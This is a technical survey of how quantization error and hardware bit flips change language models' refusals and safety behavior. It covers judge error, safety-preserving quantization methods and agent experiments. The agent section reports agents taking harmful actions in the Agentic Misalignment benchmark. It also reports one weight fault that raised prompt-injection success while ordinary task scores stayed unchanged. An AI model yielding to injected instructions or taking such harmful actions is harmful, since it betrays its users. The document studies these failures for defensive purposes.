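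General damage to the model doesn't explain the two shifts. Llama had the largest shift even though its ability to predict ordinary text fell the least of the three models. MXFP4 damaged text prediction the most in every model, yet it changed Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start result by only −0.7 points.

### What the controls rule out

Kaya then built a series of artificial models for the two cases with a clear shift. Each one changed the same weight matrices as the real 4-bit build.

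| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error, stored at 16 bits ($W+E$) | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirror image ($W-E$) | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error ($W+\tfrac{1}{2}E$) | +2.7 | −5.8 |
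| Twice the error ($W+2E$) | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The build that stores the real error at 16 bits has the same weight values as the quantized model but uses ordinary 16-bit arithmetic instead of 4-bit kernels. Both shifts still appeared in this build, so they come from the weights rather than the kernels.

The mirror build changes every weight by the same amount as the real build, but in the opposite direction. If the shift came from the size of the error, or from large errors in sensitive places, the mirror build should have shifted the same way. Both of its estimates had the opposite sign. Neither is significant on its own, but each differs clearly from the real build's.

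Shuffling keeps the same error values within each group of 64 weights but assigns them to different weights. This tests whether the mix of large and small errors is enough to cause the shift. The random-noise builds match only the overall size of the error in each row of a matrix. On average, the six shuffled and random builds moved Qwen2.5-3B by +0.4 points and Llama by −1.1, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

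Scaling the error tests whether the response is proportional to it. For a small enough error, one would expect the compliance rate $r$ to follow a straight line:

$$r(W + aE) \approx r(W) + a \cdot k$$

Here $a$ is the scale and $k$ depends on the pattern of $E$. The effect is proportional to the error and changes sign when the error is reversed. Across unrelated errors, $k$ averages near zero. The measurements came fairly close to this. Each full unit of rounding error raised harmful output by 4.6 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered compliance by 7.2 points in Llama.

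The half-size error in Llama is the most worrying case for anyone who relies on a quality check. It raised perplexity on harmless text by about 0.5 percent, which few developers would notice, but the model already complied 5.8 points less often.

The result is clearer for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama, which may have some general tendency to comply less when its weights are disturbed, in addition to the effect of the specific error. Averaging the shifts of the real and mirror builds isolates the part that does not depend on the sign of the error. For Llama, that part is −3.3 points, about a third of the real shift. Its three shuffled builds had an average shift of −4.8 points, about half the real shift. Six random builds per model are too few to measure such a tendency well.

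Results from other quantizers suggest that the method matters, though its effects were not predictable. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B (+4.8 points) but not in Llama (+1.0). The GGUF format Q4_K_M did not significantly shift either model, although it changed 15.8 and 11.5 percent of the labels. Its extra half bit per weight does not explain the lack of a significant shift in Qwen2.5-3B, because a round-to-nearest build of the same size still shifted that model by 4.1 points.

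MXFP4's error in Llama is almost unrelated to the round-to-nearest error (a cosine similarity of 0.07, where 0 means unrelated), but MXFP4 lowered compliance even more, by 16.0 points. How similar two errors are is evidently a poor guide to whether they will have similar effects.

### A weak link to the refusal direction

If a build complies more because its activations have moved away from refusal, they should be lower along the refusal direction. Kaya measured their position along it just before each build continued the reply. In Qwen2.5-3B, the position fell by 0.80 with the real error and rose by 0.13 with its mirror image, as expected. It also fell further as the error grew.

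But several builds moved almost as far without becoming more compliant. One random-noise build fell by 0.66 and the MXFP4 build by 0.61. On the free-start prompts, the real 4-bit build moved even further, by 1.42, but its behavior did not shift significantly. Across 15 builds, the correlation between movement and compliance was −0.44, which could be due to chance.

The correlation was slightly stronger for Llama, at −0.54 across 14 builds, but the build with twice the error did not fit the pattern. Its compliance fell the most, even though its activations moved in the direction that should have increased compliance.

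### Judges whose mistakes change with precision

The other explanation is that the measured change is partly an error of the judge. Abbas and colleagues derived when this can happen. Let $\pi$ be the true share of prompts that a model refuses. The judge's sensitivity $s$ is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals, and its specificity $c$ is the share of other answers that it correctly labels as something else. The refusal rate it records is

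$$m = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

The first term counts refusals it caught and the second counts answers it mistook for refusals. Now write this for the original model ($o$) and the quantized one ($q$) and subtract. Adding and subtracting what the original's judge error would have given at the new rate $\pi_q$ leads to

$$m_q - m_o = (s_o + c_o - 1)(\pi_q - \pi_o) + (s_q - s_o)\pi_q - (c_q - c_o)(1-\pi_q)$$

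If the judge makes the same mistakes at both precisions, the last two terms are zero. Any judge better than chance has $s_o + c_o$ between 1 and 2, so these mistakes can shrink a real change but can't create or reverse one. If the mistakes differ between precisions, the last two terms can create an apparent change or reverse a real one.

Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 prompts, and the judge has 90 percent sensitivity and specificity. The judge records 72 real refusals and 2 false ones, or 74 percent. If quantization lowers the true rate to 70 percent, the judge records 66 percent, a drop of 8 points instead of 10.

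Now suppose the quantized model still refuses 80 prompts but words its refusals differently, and the judge catches only 80 percent of them. The judge records 64 real refusals and 2 false ones, so the measured rate is again 66 percent. It has dropped by the same 8 points, although the model refuses as often as before. Even if the true rate had risen to 85 percent, this judge would have recorded 69.5 percent, a drop of 4.5 points.

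Simple details can cause such errors. The group's first detector looked for 30 phrases in the first 200 characters of an answer. It missed "I can't" when a model wrote it with a curly apostrophe, and it missed refusals that came after a long preamble. A corrected version recognized straight and curly apostrophes and searched the whole answer. Two people labeled a set of 90 answers, chosen to include many difficult cases. The first version found 33 percent of the refusals in this set, and the corrected version found 80 percent.

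Abbas and colleagues then estimated how much of the measured effect was real. They ran eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights on AdvBench at 16, 8 and 4 bits, which gave 12,480 answers. They sorted the answers into four groups, based on whether the corrected phrase list flagged them and whether a safety classifier, Llama Guard, did. They used the human labels to calculate the shares of true refusals and harmful answers in each group, then multiplied these shares by the group sizes at each precision to estimate how many of all the answers were true refusals and how many were harmful.

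| Measure | 16-bit | 4-bit | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, corrected phrase list | 58.0% | 53.3% | −4.7 |
| Refusals, corrected with human labels | 63.6% | 60.0% | −3.6 |
| Harmful compliance, corrected with human labels | 28.0% | 30.6% | +2.6 |

The phrase list showed refusals falling by 4.7 points. By this estimate, about 2.6 of those points were harmful answers, 1.0 were harmless answers that were not refusals, and 1.1 were refusals that the list had missed. WildGuard, a larger classifier, gave a higher estimate of the increase in harmful answers, 3.9 points at 4 bits. At 8 bits, the models refused slightly more on every measure.

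The human correction is less certain than its narrow confidence interval of 1.7 to 3.5 points suggests. It assumes that the share of harmful answers within each of the four groups is the same at 4 bits as at 16 bits, which is close to assuming away the problem the study set out to measure. If that share were just 2.6 points lower at 4 bits in every group, the rise in harmful compliance would disappear. The labeled answers can't show whether this is the case, because they are consistent with a difference anywhere from −23 to +31 points. The two annotators also often disagreed before settling on final labels, with a kappa of 0.38 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

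The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. WildGuard and the corrected phrase list agreed for all eight models on whether 4-bit quantization had raised or lowered refusals.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, because the scoring method can change whether quantization appears to raise or lower accuracy. Abbas and colleagues tested SmolLM2-1.7B on 2,000 questions that ask it to tell a correct answer from an invented one. When they scored each answer by its average probability per token, 4-bit quantization raised accuracy by 9.8 points. When the model chose between lettered options in their original order, quantization lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. The results differed partly because quantization changed how often models preferred the first option.

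### How much do these explanations cover?

Build-specific error can explain why some audits find that quantization raises compliance and others find that it lowers it. In Kaya's Llama tests, six artificial errors of the same size changed compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. Careful audits of two different builds could therefore disagree by more than ten points and both be correct. Build-specific error would also help explain why Kharinaev and colleagues found that no quantization method was consistently the safest.

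The smaller models in Abbas and colleagues' study show the same variety. After 4-bit quantization, Qwen2.5-0.5B's refusal rate on a set of safe prompts rose by 22.4 percentage points, while the rate for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from the same family, fell by 15.2 points. The average across all eight models rose only from 18.6 to 19.1 percent, so reporting the average alone would have hidden these changes.

The largest losses are much harder to explain this way. Kadadekar measured drops of more than 50 points in some AWQ and GPTQ builds, while the largest significant shift in any of Kaya's quantized builds was 16 points, and even doubling the rounding error produced a shift of only 18. A failed conversion is one possible cause, and Kaya excluded a GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B because it had become almost useless at predicting text. But Kadadekar's builds still wrote well enough to pass a quality check, so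 a general breakdown like that doesn't explain their losses either.

Judge error matters most when the measured effect is only a few points. An error of about one point, as in the human-labeled estimate, can affect whether a small audit finds a loss, but it can't make a stable model appear to have lost half its refusals.

A judge's errors can also hide a loss. In Kaya's forced-start test, Qwen2.5-3B's shift was 6.2 points by the judge's labels and 19.4 by Kaya's own blind labels (interval 6.0 to 33.4). The judge, a 4-bit model, labeled 21.1 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, compared with 38.3 percent by the human labels. These figures imply that it caught about half of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the others. If those rates were the same for both builds, then by the formula above a true shift of about 14 points would be recorded as 6.2, so a constant error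 could account for much of the gap between the two estimates.

The choice of prompts may matter as much as either explanation. Each of Kaya's two shifts appeared in only one of the two settings. The language of the prompts also matters, and most audits use only English. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. With 4-bit AWQ, the share of safe answers changed by between −2.6 and +0.7 points in English, but it fell in every model in Korean, by up to 5.6 points, and in Arabic, by up to 7.2.

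### Choosing a less harmful rounding error

If the pattern of the error matters, a developer might be able to choose one that leaves refusals intact. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, do this by transforming the weights before rounding them. In a layer that multiplies weights $W$ by activations $X$, one can insert a matrix $T$ and its inverse without changing the result:

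$$WX = (WT)(T^{-1}X)$$

At full precision every choice of $T$ gives the same answer. Once the computer rounds $WT$ and $T^{-1}X$ to 4 bits, different choices give different errors. Existing methods search for the $T$ that makes the quantized model's output as close as possible to the original's. Wee and colleagues changed the target of the search to

$$\mathcal{L} = D(p_{\text{tuned}}, p_{\text{quantized}}) - 0.75 \, D(p_{\text{base}}, p_{\text{quantized}})$$

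where $D$ measures how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another. Minimizing this pulls the quantized model toward the safety-trained original and pushes it away from the base model, which has had no safety training. The pull uses the 500 tokens that the safety-trained model considers most likely. The push uses the 500 tokens on which the two reference models differ most. Without that restriction, a slightly stronger push destroyed the model's ability to predict text.

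Their main test was SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6 percent before quantization, 57.5 when quantized with the best competing method and 60.1 with theirs. The gains were smaller for Llama 2 7B (0.8 points) and Qwen2 7B (0.3).

These results provide little evidence about refusal, because answering a question about safety is a different task from declining a harmful request, and multiple-choice scores can depend heavily on the scoring method. The group also tested Qwen2 7B on AdvBench, where its build resisted harmful requests better than the competing ones. The advantage on Llama 3.1 may partly result from tuning, because the weight of 0.75 gave the best score on the same model and benchmark. Weights of 0.5 and 1 gave 58.1 and 59.0 percent, not far above the 58.0 percent from matching the original's probabilities alone.

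The method is easy to apply because it needs no harmful examples. Its target doesn't refer to harm, and its calibration text comes from Wikipedia. But the base and tuned models differ in many ways besides safety, so part of the method's effect is presumably to preserve tone or formatting.

### Protecting the weights that matter most

A more direct approach is to leave the most important weights unrounded. Al Hakim and colleagues score each weight by how strongly it affects the model's performance on safety data, minus how strongly it affects performance on general data:

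$$\text{score} = I_{\text{safety}} - \beta \, I_{\text{general}}$$

Each $I$ is the average squared gradient, which measures how sharply the model's error on that data would change if the weight changed slightly. The method computes a similar score for social bias, adds the two scores, and keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits. AWQ rounds the rest to 4 bits.

In their main tests they protected 60 percent of the weights. That costs much of the memory that quantization is supposed to save:

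$$0.6 \times 16 + 0.4 \times 4 = 11.2 \text{ bits per weight}$$

An ordinary 8-bit build would be smaller than the protected build, and 8-bit quantization rarely changes refusal rates by much. In the group's tests, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 6.1 percent of one set of requests at 16 bits, 5.6 percent with LLM.int8() and 4.3 percent in the protected build. Protecting only 20 percent of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits per weight. That build gave harmful answers to 4.8 percent of the requests, but its SafetyBench accuracy fell to 73.8 percent, from 76.5 percent for the original model.

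The strangest results were in other languages. Llama answered 15.2 percent of harmful requests in Korean safely in its original form, 9.6 percent with plain AWQ and 66.1 percent with protection. In Arabic, the share rose from 31.9 percent in the original to 89.1 percent with protection. The protected build keeps most of the original's weights and rounds the rest, so its behavior should fall somewhere between that of the original and the AWQ build. Instead, its safe-answer rate was more than 50 points above the original's in both languages, which goes beyond preserving refusals, and the study doesn't establish why. The build may refuse far more of everything in those languages. The group checked that it still followed instructions about as well on AlpacaEval, a general test, but none of the study's four safety benchmarks measures over-refusal.

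A build that protected a random 60 percent of the weights would show how much the scoring contributes. The nearest comparison, with Q-resafe's scoring rule, gave mixed results. With 60 percent of the weights protected, Q-resafe's rule led to fewer harmful answers on one benchmark (3.8 percent instead of 4.3) and more on another (8.3 percent instead of 7.3). The second benchmark has 300 prompts, so the difference there is three answers.

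### Repairing a model during or after quantization

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repairs safety after a model has been quantized. It identifies the weights most important to safety, then adjusts them by training the model to prefer the safer answer in each of many pairs. The study assessed four categories of quantization methods with three types of calibration data.

The extra training makes this approach more demanding than changing the rounding. Wee and colleagues, who propose a competing method, say this one requires specially prepared data and works only with weight-only quantization that keeps some weights at higher precision. Al Hakim and colleagues reimplemented the rule for choosing weights but not the training that follows, so their comparison doesn't test the complete method.

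Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, address a different problem. Fine-tuning a model for a new task can weaken its refusals, especially if the training data contains harmful examples, and they use quantization to repair that damage. They first train a simple classifier for each layer of the original, safety-trained model. It draws a boundary between the activations that harmful prompts produce and those that harmless ones produce, using a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$. When they quantize the fine-tuned model, they adjust the scaling and clipping of its numbers in two ways. For harmless prompts, the activations should stay as they were. For harmful prompts, the method minimizes

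$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}\right)$$

where $h$ is the quantized activation. This value is small when $h$ lies well on the harmful side of the boundary, so the quantized model should once again treat the prompt as harmful.

In the main test, the group replaced 10 percent of a set of general instructions with harmful examples and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the result. The model then gave harmful answers to 44.2 percent of AdvBench prompts. After the repair, at 8 bits, that rate fell to 8.7 percent, while accuracy on a knowledge test went from 48.3 to 47.8. Results were similar for Gemma 2 9B (67.1 to 4.0 percent) and Qwen2.5 7B (60.4 to 5.8 percent).

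With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the repaired Llama gave harmful answers to 13.6 percent of the prompts. When Tan and colleagues used 4 bits for both, the figure dropped to 2.9 percent, but only because the model had become incoherent. Its accuracy on the knowledge test was 28.4 percent, close to guessing among four options. They describe the lower harmful score as meaningless.

The large repairs at 8 bits suggest that quantization can do more than add noise when it is optimized for a purpose. The group did not test whether the method would help an ordinary model whose refusals had been weakened only by rounding.

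| Study | Quantizers tested | Models | Cost of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wee and colleagues | One transformation framework, at 4 bits for weights and activations | Five, 7B to 13B | About 26 minutes on one A100 for a 7B model, compared with 22 without it; requires the base model |
| Al Hakim and colleagues | AWQ | Three, 7B to 8B | No retraining; about 11 bits per weight in the main tests |
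| *Q-resafe* | Four categories | Not compared here | Preference data and further training |
| Tan and colleagues | OmniQuant, at several precisions | Three, 7B to 9B | 1.4 hours on an A6000 or about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090 for a 7B model; 200 calibration prompts |

Kaya found that AWQ and round-to-nearest affected the same Llama model differently at the same number of bits. A method that preserves refusals with one quantizer could therefore fail with another, although Wee et al. and Tan et al. both say their methods should carry over. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and otherwise comparing each quantized model with its original.

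## What do random hardware faults do to a model's safety behavior?

Most random hardware faults have no visible effect on a language model. Many of the others crash the program or garble the answer, and a few leave the model fluent but wrong. In the main experiment on safety behavior, average effects were mixed and mostly small, but one fault made a model much easier to manipulate while it still completed its tasks. There is very little direct evidence about how faults affect refusals.

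### Where accidental faults come from

Stray particles, manufacturing defects, wear and noise in the supply voltage can all cause bit flips. Engineers sometimes lower the voltage to save energy, which makes flips more likely, as Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*.

Aging seems to be a major cause of GPU defects. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment had caught a quarter of the defects. Another quarter appeared within two months of deployment, another 10 percent within six months, and the remaining 40 percent only after around a year. According to the vendor's analysis, long periods of heavy computation had probably changed the circuits' electrical resistance. Once a GPU began making errors, its error rate usually rose.

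How long an error lasts depends on where it occurs. A transient error corrupts one calculation and does not recur, although it can affect the rest of an answer if it leaves a wrong number in the key-value cache. A corrupted weight stays wrong until someone reloads the model. A defective chip keeps producing new errors, often only for certain inputs, and reloading the model does not stop them.

### Why the position of the bit matters

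BF16 stores the number 0.5 as 0 01111110 0000000. The eight exponent bits encode 126, and subtracting 127 gives an exponent of −1, so the value is $2^{-1}$. The table shows how flipping different bits changes this value.

| Bit flipped | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50390625 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ |
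| Sign bit | −0.5 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit changes a stored exponent of 126 to 254, which multiplies the number by $2^{128}$. In numbers of magnitude 2 or more, that bit is already 1, so flipping it shrinks them to nearly zero. But nearly all of a model's weights are much smaller than 2, so this flip usually makes a weight enormous, and any sum that includes it becomes meaningless.

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of hardware faults by flipping bits in the 32-bit registers that GPU instructions read. Flipping the highest exponent bit silently changed the output in up to 23 percent of runs with GPT-2 models and 24 percent with Llama 3.2 models. Flipping the sign bit, which is next to the highest exponent bit, had far less effect. Flipping low-order bits silently changed the output in less than 1 percent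 of runs with every model.

Integer formats have no exponent, so flipping one bit of an 8-bit integer weight changes the weight by at most 128 steps, roughly the size of the largest weight in its group. This may be why OPT-125M, a small model tested in 8-bit form in *Rotated Robustness* (2026), usually withstood many random bit flips. The experiment flipped three in every 10,000 bits of the model's main weights, on the order of 200,000 bits, and repeated this 500 times with different random choices. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials but rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst. Flipping certain single bits was enough to reproduce such a collapse, so the weight's location in the network also matters.

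### How often silent corruption happens

Google and Meta described silent data corruption in their data centers in 2021. Those reports concerned clusters of CPUs (general-purpose processors), according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) gives more recent figures from training large language models. Google's Gemini runs had such an event every one to two weeks, and Meta counted six in a 54-day run on up to 16,000 GPUs. If all of Meta's GPUs ran throughout, that is about one event per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

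*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of hardware faults, covering 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. A monitoring system called Aegis found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure. The true number of incidents may be higher because Aegis checked only a sample of some operations.

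Thirty-five million GPU-hours is about 4,000 GPUs running for a year, so roughly one GPU in 300 was found to be faulty per year of use. Meta estimates about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for errors caused by cosmic rays, according to a second-hand summary in ZenML's database of AI deployments. ByteDance's experience also suggests that defects matter more than cosmic rays, because Lei and colleagues could reproduce every incident on the GPU where it had first occurred.

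These figures come from training, and the rate for chips that serve users could differ. A defective GPU doesn't necessarily corrupt many answers. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the work that had exposed each defect, some GPUs produced a wrong result every time and others only once in 100 million repetitions.

The errors also depended on the operation, the input values and the number format. Four of the GPUs made mistakes in matrix multiplication in some formats, but all four gave correct results in BF16 and FP16. Two of them made mistakes with 8-bit integers. If an operator switched a model from BF16 to 8-bit integers on one of those two GPUs, a defect that had never affected the model could begin to corrupt its answers.

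### What real faults look like

Experimenters usually imitate a fault by flipping one or two random bits in a single number. Tung and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, tested how realistic this is by simulating a data-center GPU down to its logic gates. They forced one signal at a time to stay at 0 or 1, as a permanent defect would, and ran 63 small programs on the faulty design. The work took more than three million simulator-hours and produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption.

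Of the corrupted values, 50.7 percent were zeros, typically because the fault had stopped a calculation from running. Only 1 percent were infinities or "not a number", the values that software checks most often look for. The remaining 48.3 percent were ordinary numbers with flipped bits, and fewer than 40 percent of those had just one flipped bit. Exponent bits flipped less often than mantissa bits. A single fault could also corrupt many numbers at once, and faults in the GPU's control logic often affected 20 to 75 percent of the output of one of its processor units.

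A test that flips one random bit therefore produces too many very large numbers and too few zeros to represent a defective chip, and it leaves out widespread corruption. It represents a particle strike better. The simulation covered only permanent defects and ran no language models, so it doesn't show how a burst of zeros would affect a model's refusals.

### What one fault does to an answer

Chai and colleagues injected faults into six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights. With one random bit flip, 21.7 percent of runs crashed or produced a different output, and with eight flips 85.6 percent did. Crashes made up a larger share of the affected runs as the number of flips increased. A crash can't produce a harmful answer, so the risk to safety is much lower than these totals.

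The most vulnerable component in every model was the last matrix multiplication, which produces the logits. In the smallest Qwen model, more than 18 percent of the errors that reached this step's output changed the model's answer, compared with generally less than 2 percent for normalization steps. An error in this step acts directly on the logit margin, and no later layer can reduce its effect.

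*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) compares one-time errors with corrupted weights. It injected single bit flips into three models with 4 to 9 billion weights on 13 tasks, and average accuracy fell by up to 5 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the models averaged 42.4 percent without faults. A bit flip in an activation while the model was reading the prompt lowered this to 40.2 percent, and a bit flip in a weight lowered it to 38.2 percent. The drop was larger for the weight because the wrong value also affected every later token.

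On multiple-choice questions, where the first token of the reply is usually the answer, the order reversed, and flipped activations did more harm than flipped weights. In a set of yes-or-no questions, a flipped activation at that token lowered average accuracy from 83.7 to 79.5 percent, while a flipped weight lowered it only to 83.1. Refusals also depend heavily on the first few tokens, so a brief error there could affect them as much as a lasting one, though Huang and colleagues did not test this.

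Wen and colleagues found that small numbers of flipped bits mostly led to fluent answers with faulty reasoning, while larger numbers led to meaningless strings of tokens. On programming tasks, the shift between the two came at an error rate of about one bit in a billion, or about 130 flipped bits in a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights. They give the typical rate for ECC-protected memory as one bit in 100 billion to one in a trillion, or about one flipped bit or fewer in such a model. Accidental memory errors would therefore tend to leave the model able to write coherent sentences, including harmful ones.

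Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) scored refusals directly in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*. They gave Qwen3-8B a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) that made it a software company's support assistant and told it to decline medical questions. The serving engine vLLM caches one copy of the vectors for such a prompt and reuses it for every request. Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped a single bit in that copy, so the error persisted from one request to the next.

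Thirty different flips of the highest mantissa bit were each tested on 89 requests that the model had correctly declined, for a total of 2,670 trials. The flips changed the wording of 17 percent of the replies, but only 12 replies (0.45 percent) broke the rule. All 12 were to the same two requests, and they began with the required refusal but then gave medical information, for instance by linking a stiff neck to a pillow. Flipping the sign bit instead produced nine such replies, also on two requests. Changing only the batch also altered the wording of 17 percent of replies, but none of those broke the rule.

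The undamaged model sometimes failed on both requests when its answers were sampled. This fits the earlier evidence that numerical errors mostly change decisions that were already close. But the model was following a rule in its prompt, which may be easier or harder to disturb than a refusal learned in safety training. The test also used relatively mild bit flips. When the group flipped the highest exponent bit on other tasks, answers became incoherent at two of the three places they tried.

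### Agents running on a corrupted weight

An agent is a model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as an email program, reads the result and decides what to do next. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, ran agents 6,814 times on 218 tasks. They injected no fault in more than 2,400 of the runs. In each of the others, which numbered more than 4,300, they flipped two bits of one randomly chosen weight and left them flipped until the run ended.

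Two of the three benchmarks measure safety-related behavior. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, to make it do something its user did not ask for. Agentic Misalignment has the agent make consequential decisions and records whether it takes a harmful action. For AgentDojo, the group counted only pairs of clean and faulty runs in which the agent received the hidden instructions and completed its task, so that garbled runs would not be mistaken for resistance to the injection.

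| Model | Prompt-injection success, clean | Same, with faults | Harmful actions, clean | Same, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 51.3% | 49.7% | 5.6% | 4.5% |

On average, faults barely changed how often prompt injection succeeded. Harmful actions became more common in one model and slightly less common in the other two. A separate classifier of harmful behavior gave the same pattern.

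The rise of 8.9 points in Qwen3.6-27B could be due to chance. The published rates have no confidence intervals, but by a rough calculation, with 100 independent runs in each group, a difference this large would turn up about one time in five even if faults had no effect. Reaching the usual standard of significance would take more than 220 runs in each group, and more still if repeated runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

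An average can also hide individual faults with large effects. The group tested Qwen3.6-27B on all of AgentDojo with one random fault that had already caused a prompt injection to succeed. The fault raised the success rate of injections from 31 to 43 percent overall, and from 57 to 92 percent in the tasks set in the messaging program Slack. The agent still completed its ordinary tasks about as often as before (58 percent, compared with 56), so a check of ordinary task performance would not have revealed the damage.

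The group chose that fault because it had already caused a failure, so it was not typical. If some random faults make an agent easier to manipulate and others make it harder, the average effect can be near zero even when a few faults in each direction have large effects. The experiment shows that flipping two bits in one of a model's 27 billion weights can weaken its defenses without otherwise impairing it. The group replayed only this one fault, so we can't estimate from the experiment how common such faults are.

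Most of the visible damage was cruder. In 11.3 percent of the faulty AgentDojo runs, Qwen3.6-27B repeated a single token until it hit the output limit. If the weights are in BF16, one in eight random pairs of bits includes the highest exponent bit, so a similar share of runs would fail this way if every flip of that bit caused repetition. But the other two models repeated a token like this in only 1.3 and 4.8 percent of runs, so many flips of that bit must have had milder effects. Agents never recovered from the repetition, but they did recover from 3 to 26 percent of badly formed tool calls, depending on the model, usually by trying again after a call failed.

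A few faulty runs contained errors that would be hard to notice. The agent wrote normally and made valid tool calls, but it misread a number, changed a transaction without a good reason, or reported a problem to the wrong person. These are individual examples, and a model running without faults can make the same mistakes.

### Faults during training

A fault during training can change the finished model's weights. Training alternates between a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight to improve them. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into the matrix multiplications of three models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Only flips in exponent bits raised the models' prediction error, and faults in the backward pass caused nearly all the lasting damage.

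The main test injected a fault about every 100 steps, far more often than real hardware would produce one. After 10,000 steps, the largest model's loss was 3.34 instead of 3.26, and the faults had set the models back by about 3,000 to 4,000 steps. The group then added a detector that repeats a step when the size of the weight updates jumps suddenly. This restored the loss to 3.26 and added about 1 percent to the training time.

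Other researchers have used hardware that was actually defective. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues compared training on machines that a cloud provider had removed from service with training on healthy ones. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, the errors led models to different final weights, and loss sometimes jumped suddenly during fine-tuning. A later study of faulty hardware, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, found that the damage depended strongly on how stable the training was to begin with.

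None of these training studies measured refusals or any other safety behavior. A normal loss is weak evidence that refusals are intact. In the injection experiments, the weights drifted from those of the fault-free run even when the loss did not change, and quantized models have lost refusals while still producing good text. Safety training also comes late, so fewer training steps remain that could correct an error.

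A fault during training happens before the developer tests the finished model, so the safety evaluation runs on weights that already include any changes the fault made. This isn't true of a fault that occurs on a server months later.

### What error-correcting memory catches

ECC stores extra check bits alongside the data. In a small example, three check bits protect four data bits. The first records whether data bits 1, 2 and 4 contain an even or odd number of ones, the second does the same for bits 1, 3 and 4, and the third for bits 2, 3 and 4. If bit 3 flips, the second and third checks fail and the first passes. Bit 3 is the only data bit covered by the second and third checks but not the first, so the hardware can identify it and flip it back.

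A fourth check bit covers all the other bits and lets the hardware tell one flip from two. A single flip changes whether the total number of ones is even or odd, but two flips leave it unchanged. If this check passes but others fail, the hardware reports an error it can't repair. Three flips can look the same as one, and the hardware then changes the wrong bit and passes on bad data without warning. Real memory uses longer words, but the usual codes have the same limits.

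Rubey and colleagues chose two-bit faults for the agent experiment because common ECC can't correct them, but it can normally detect them, since both bits of one weight would usually sit in the same protected word. Their results therefore apply most directly to memory without ECC, or to errors it misses.

ECC does not check arithmetic, where most of the confirmed faults at ByteDance arose. Zheng and colleagues found no relationship between a GPU's ECC error count and its silent errors, and they ruled out memory as the source in their cases. Lei and colleagues did find one GPU with a memory fault, which flipped a single bit in a stored number. ECC should have corrected the error but never triggered. Yamamoto and Matsuura point out that some cloud providers also leave ECC off by default because it reduces available memory and speed.

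### Checking the results

Software can test a matrix multiplication with a checksum. If $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, then

$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

The left side adds up each row of the finished product. The right side reaches the same totals by a much cheaper route, because it multiplies $A$ by a single column. For example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

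The rows of the product add up to 41 and 93. The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying the first matrix by those two sums also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty chip had returned 54 instead of 50, the second row would add up to 97 and the check would fail.

Rounding also makes the two sides of the checksum comparison differ slightly, so the software has to tolerate small mismatches. In Lei and colleagues' tests, the smallest errors that checksums computed from BF16 results could catch were about 10,000 times as large as the smallest that FP32 checksums could catch. Aegis therefore uses the more precise running totals inside the GPU.

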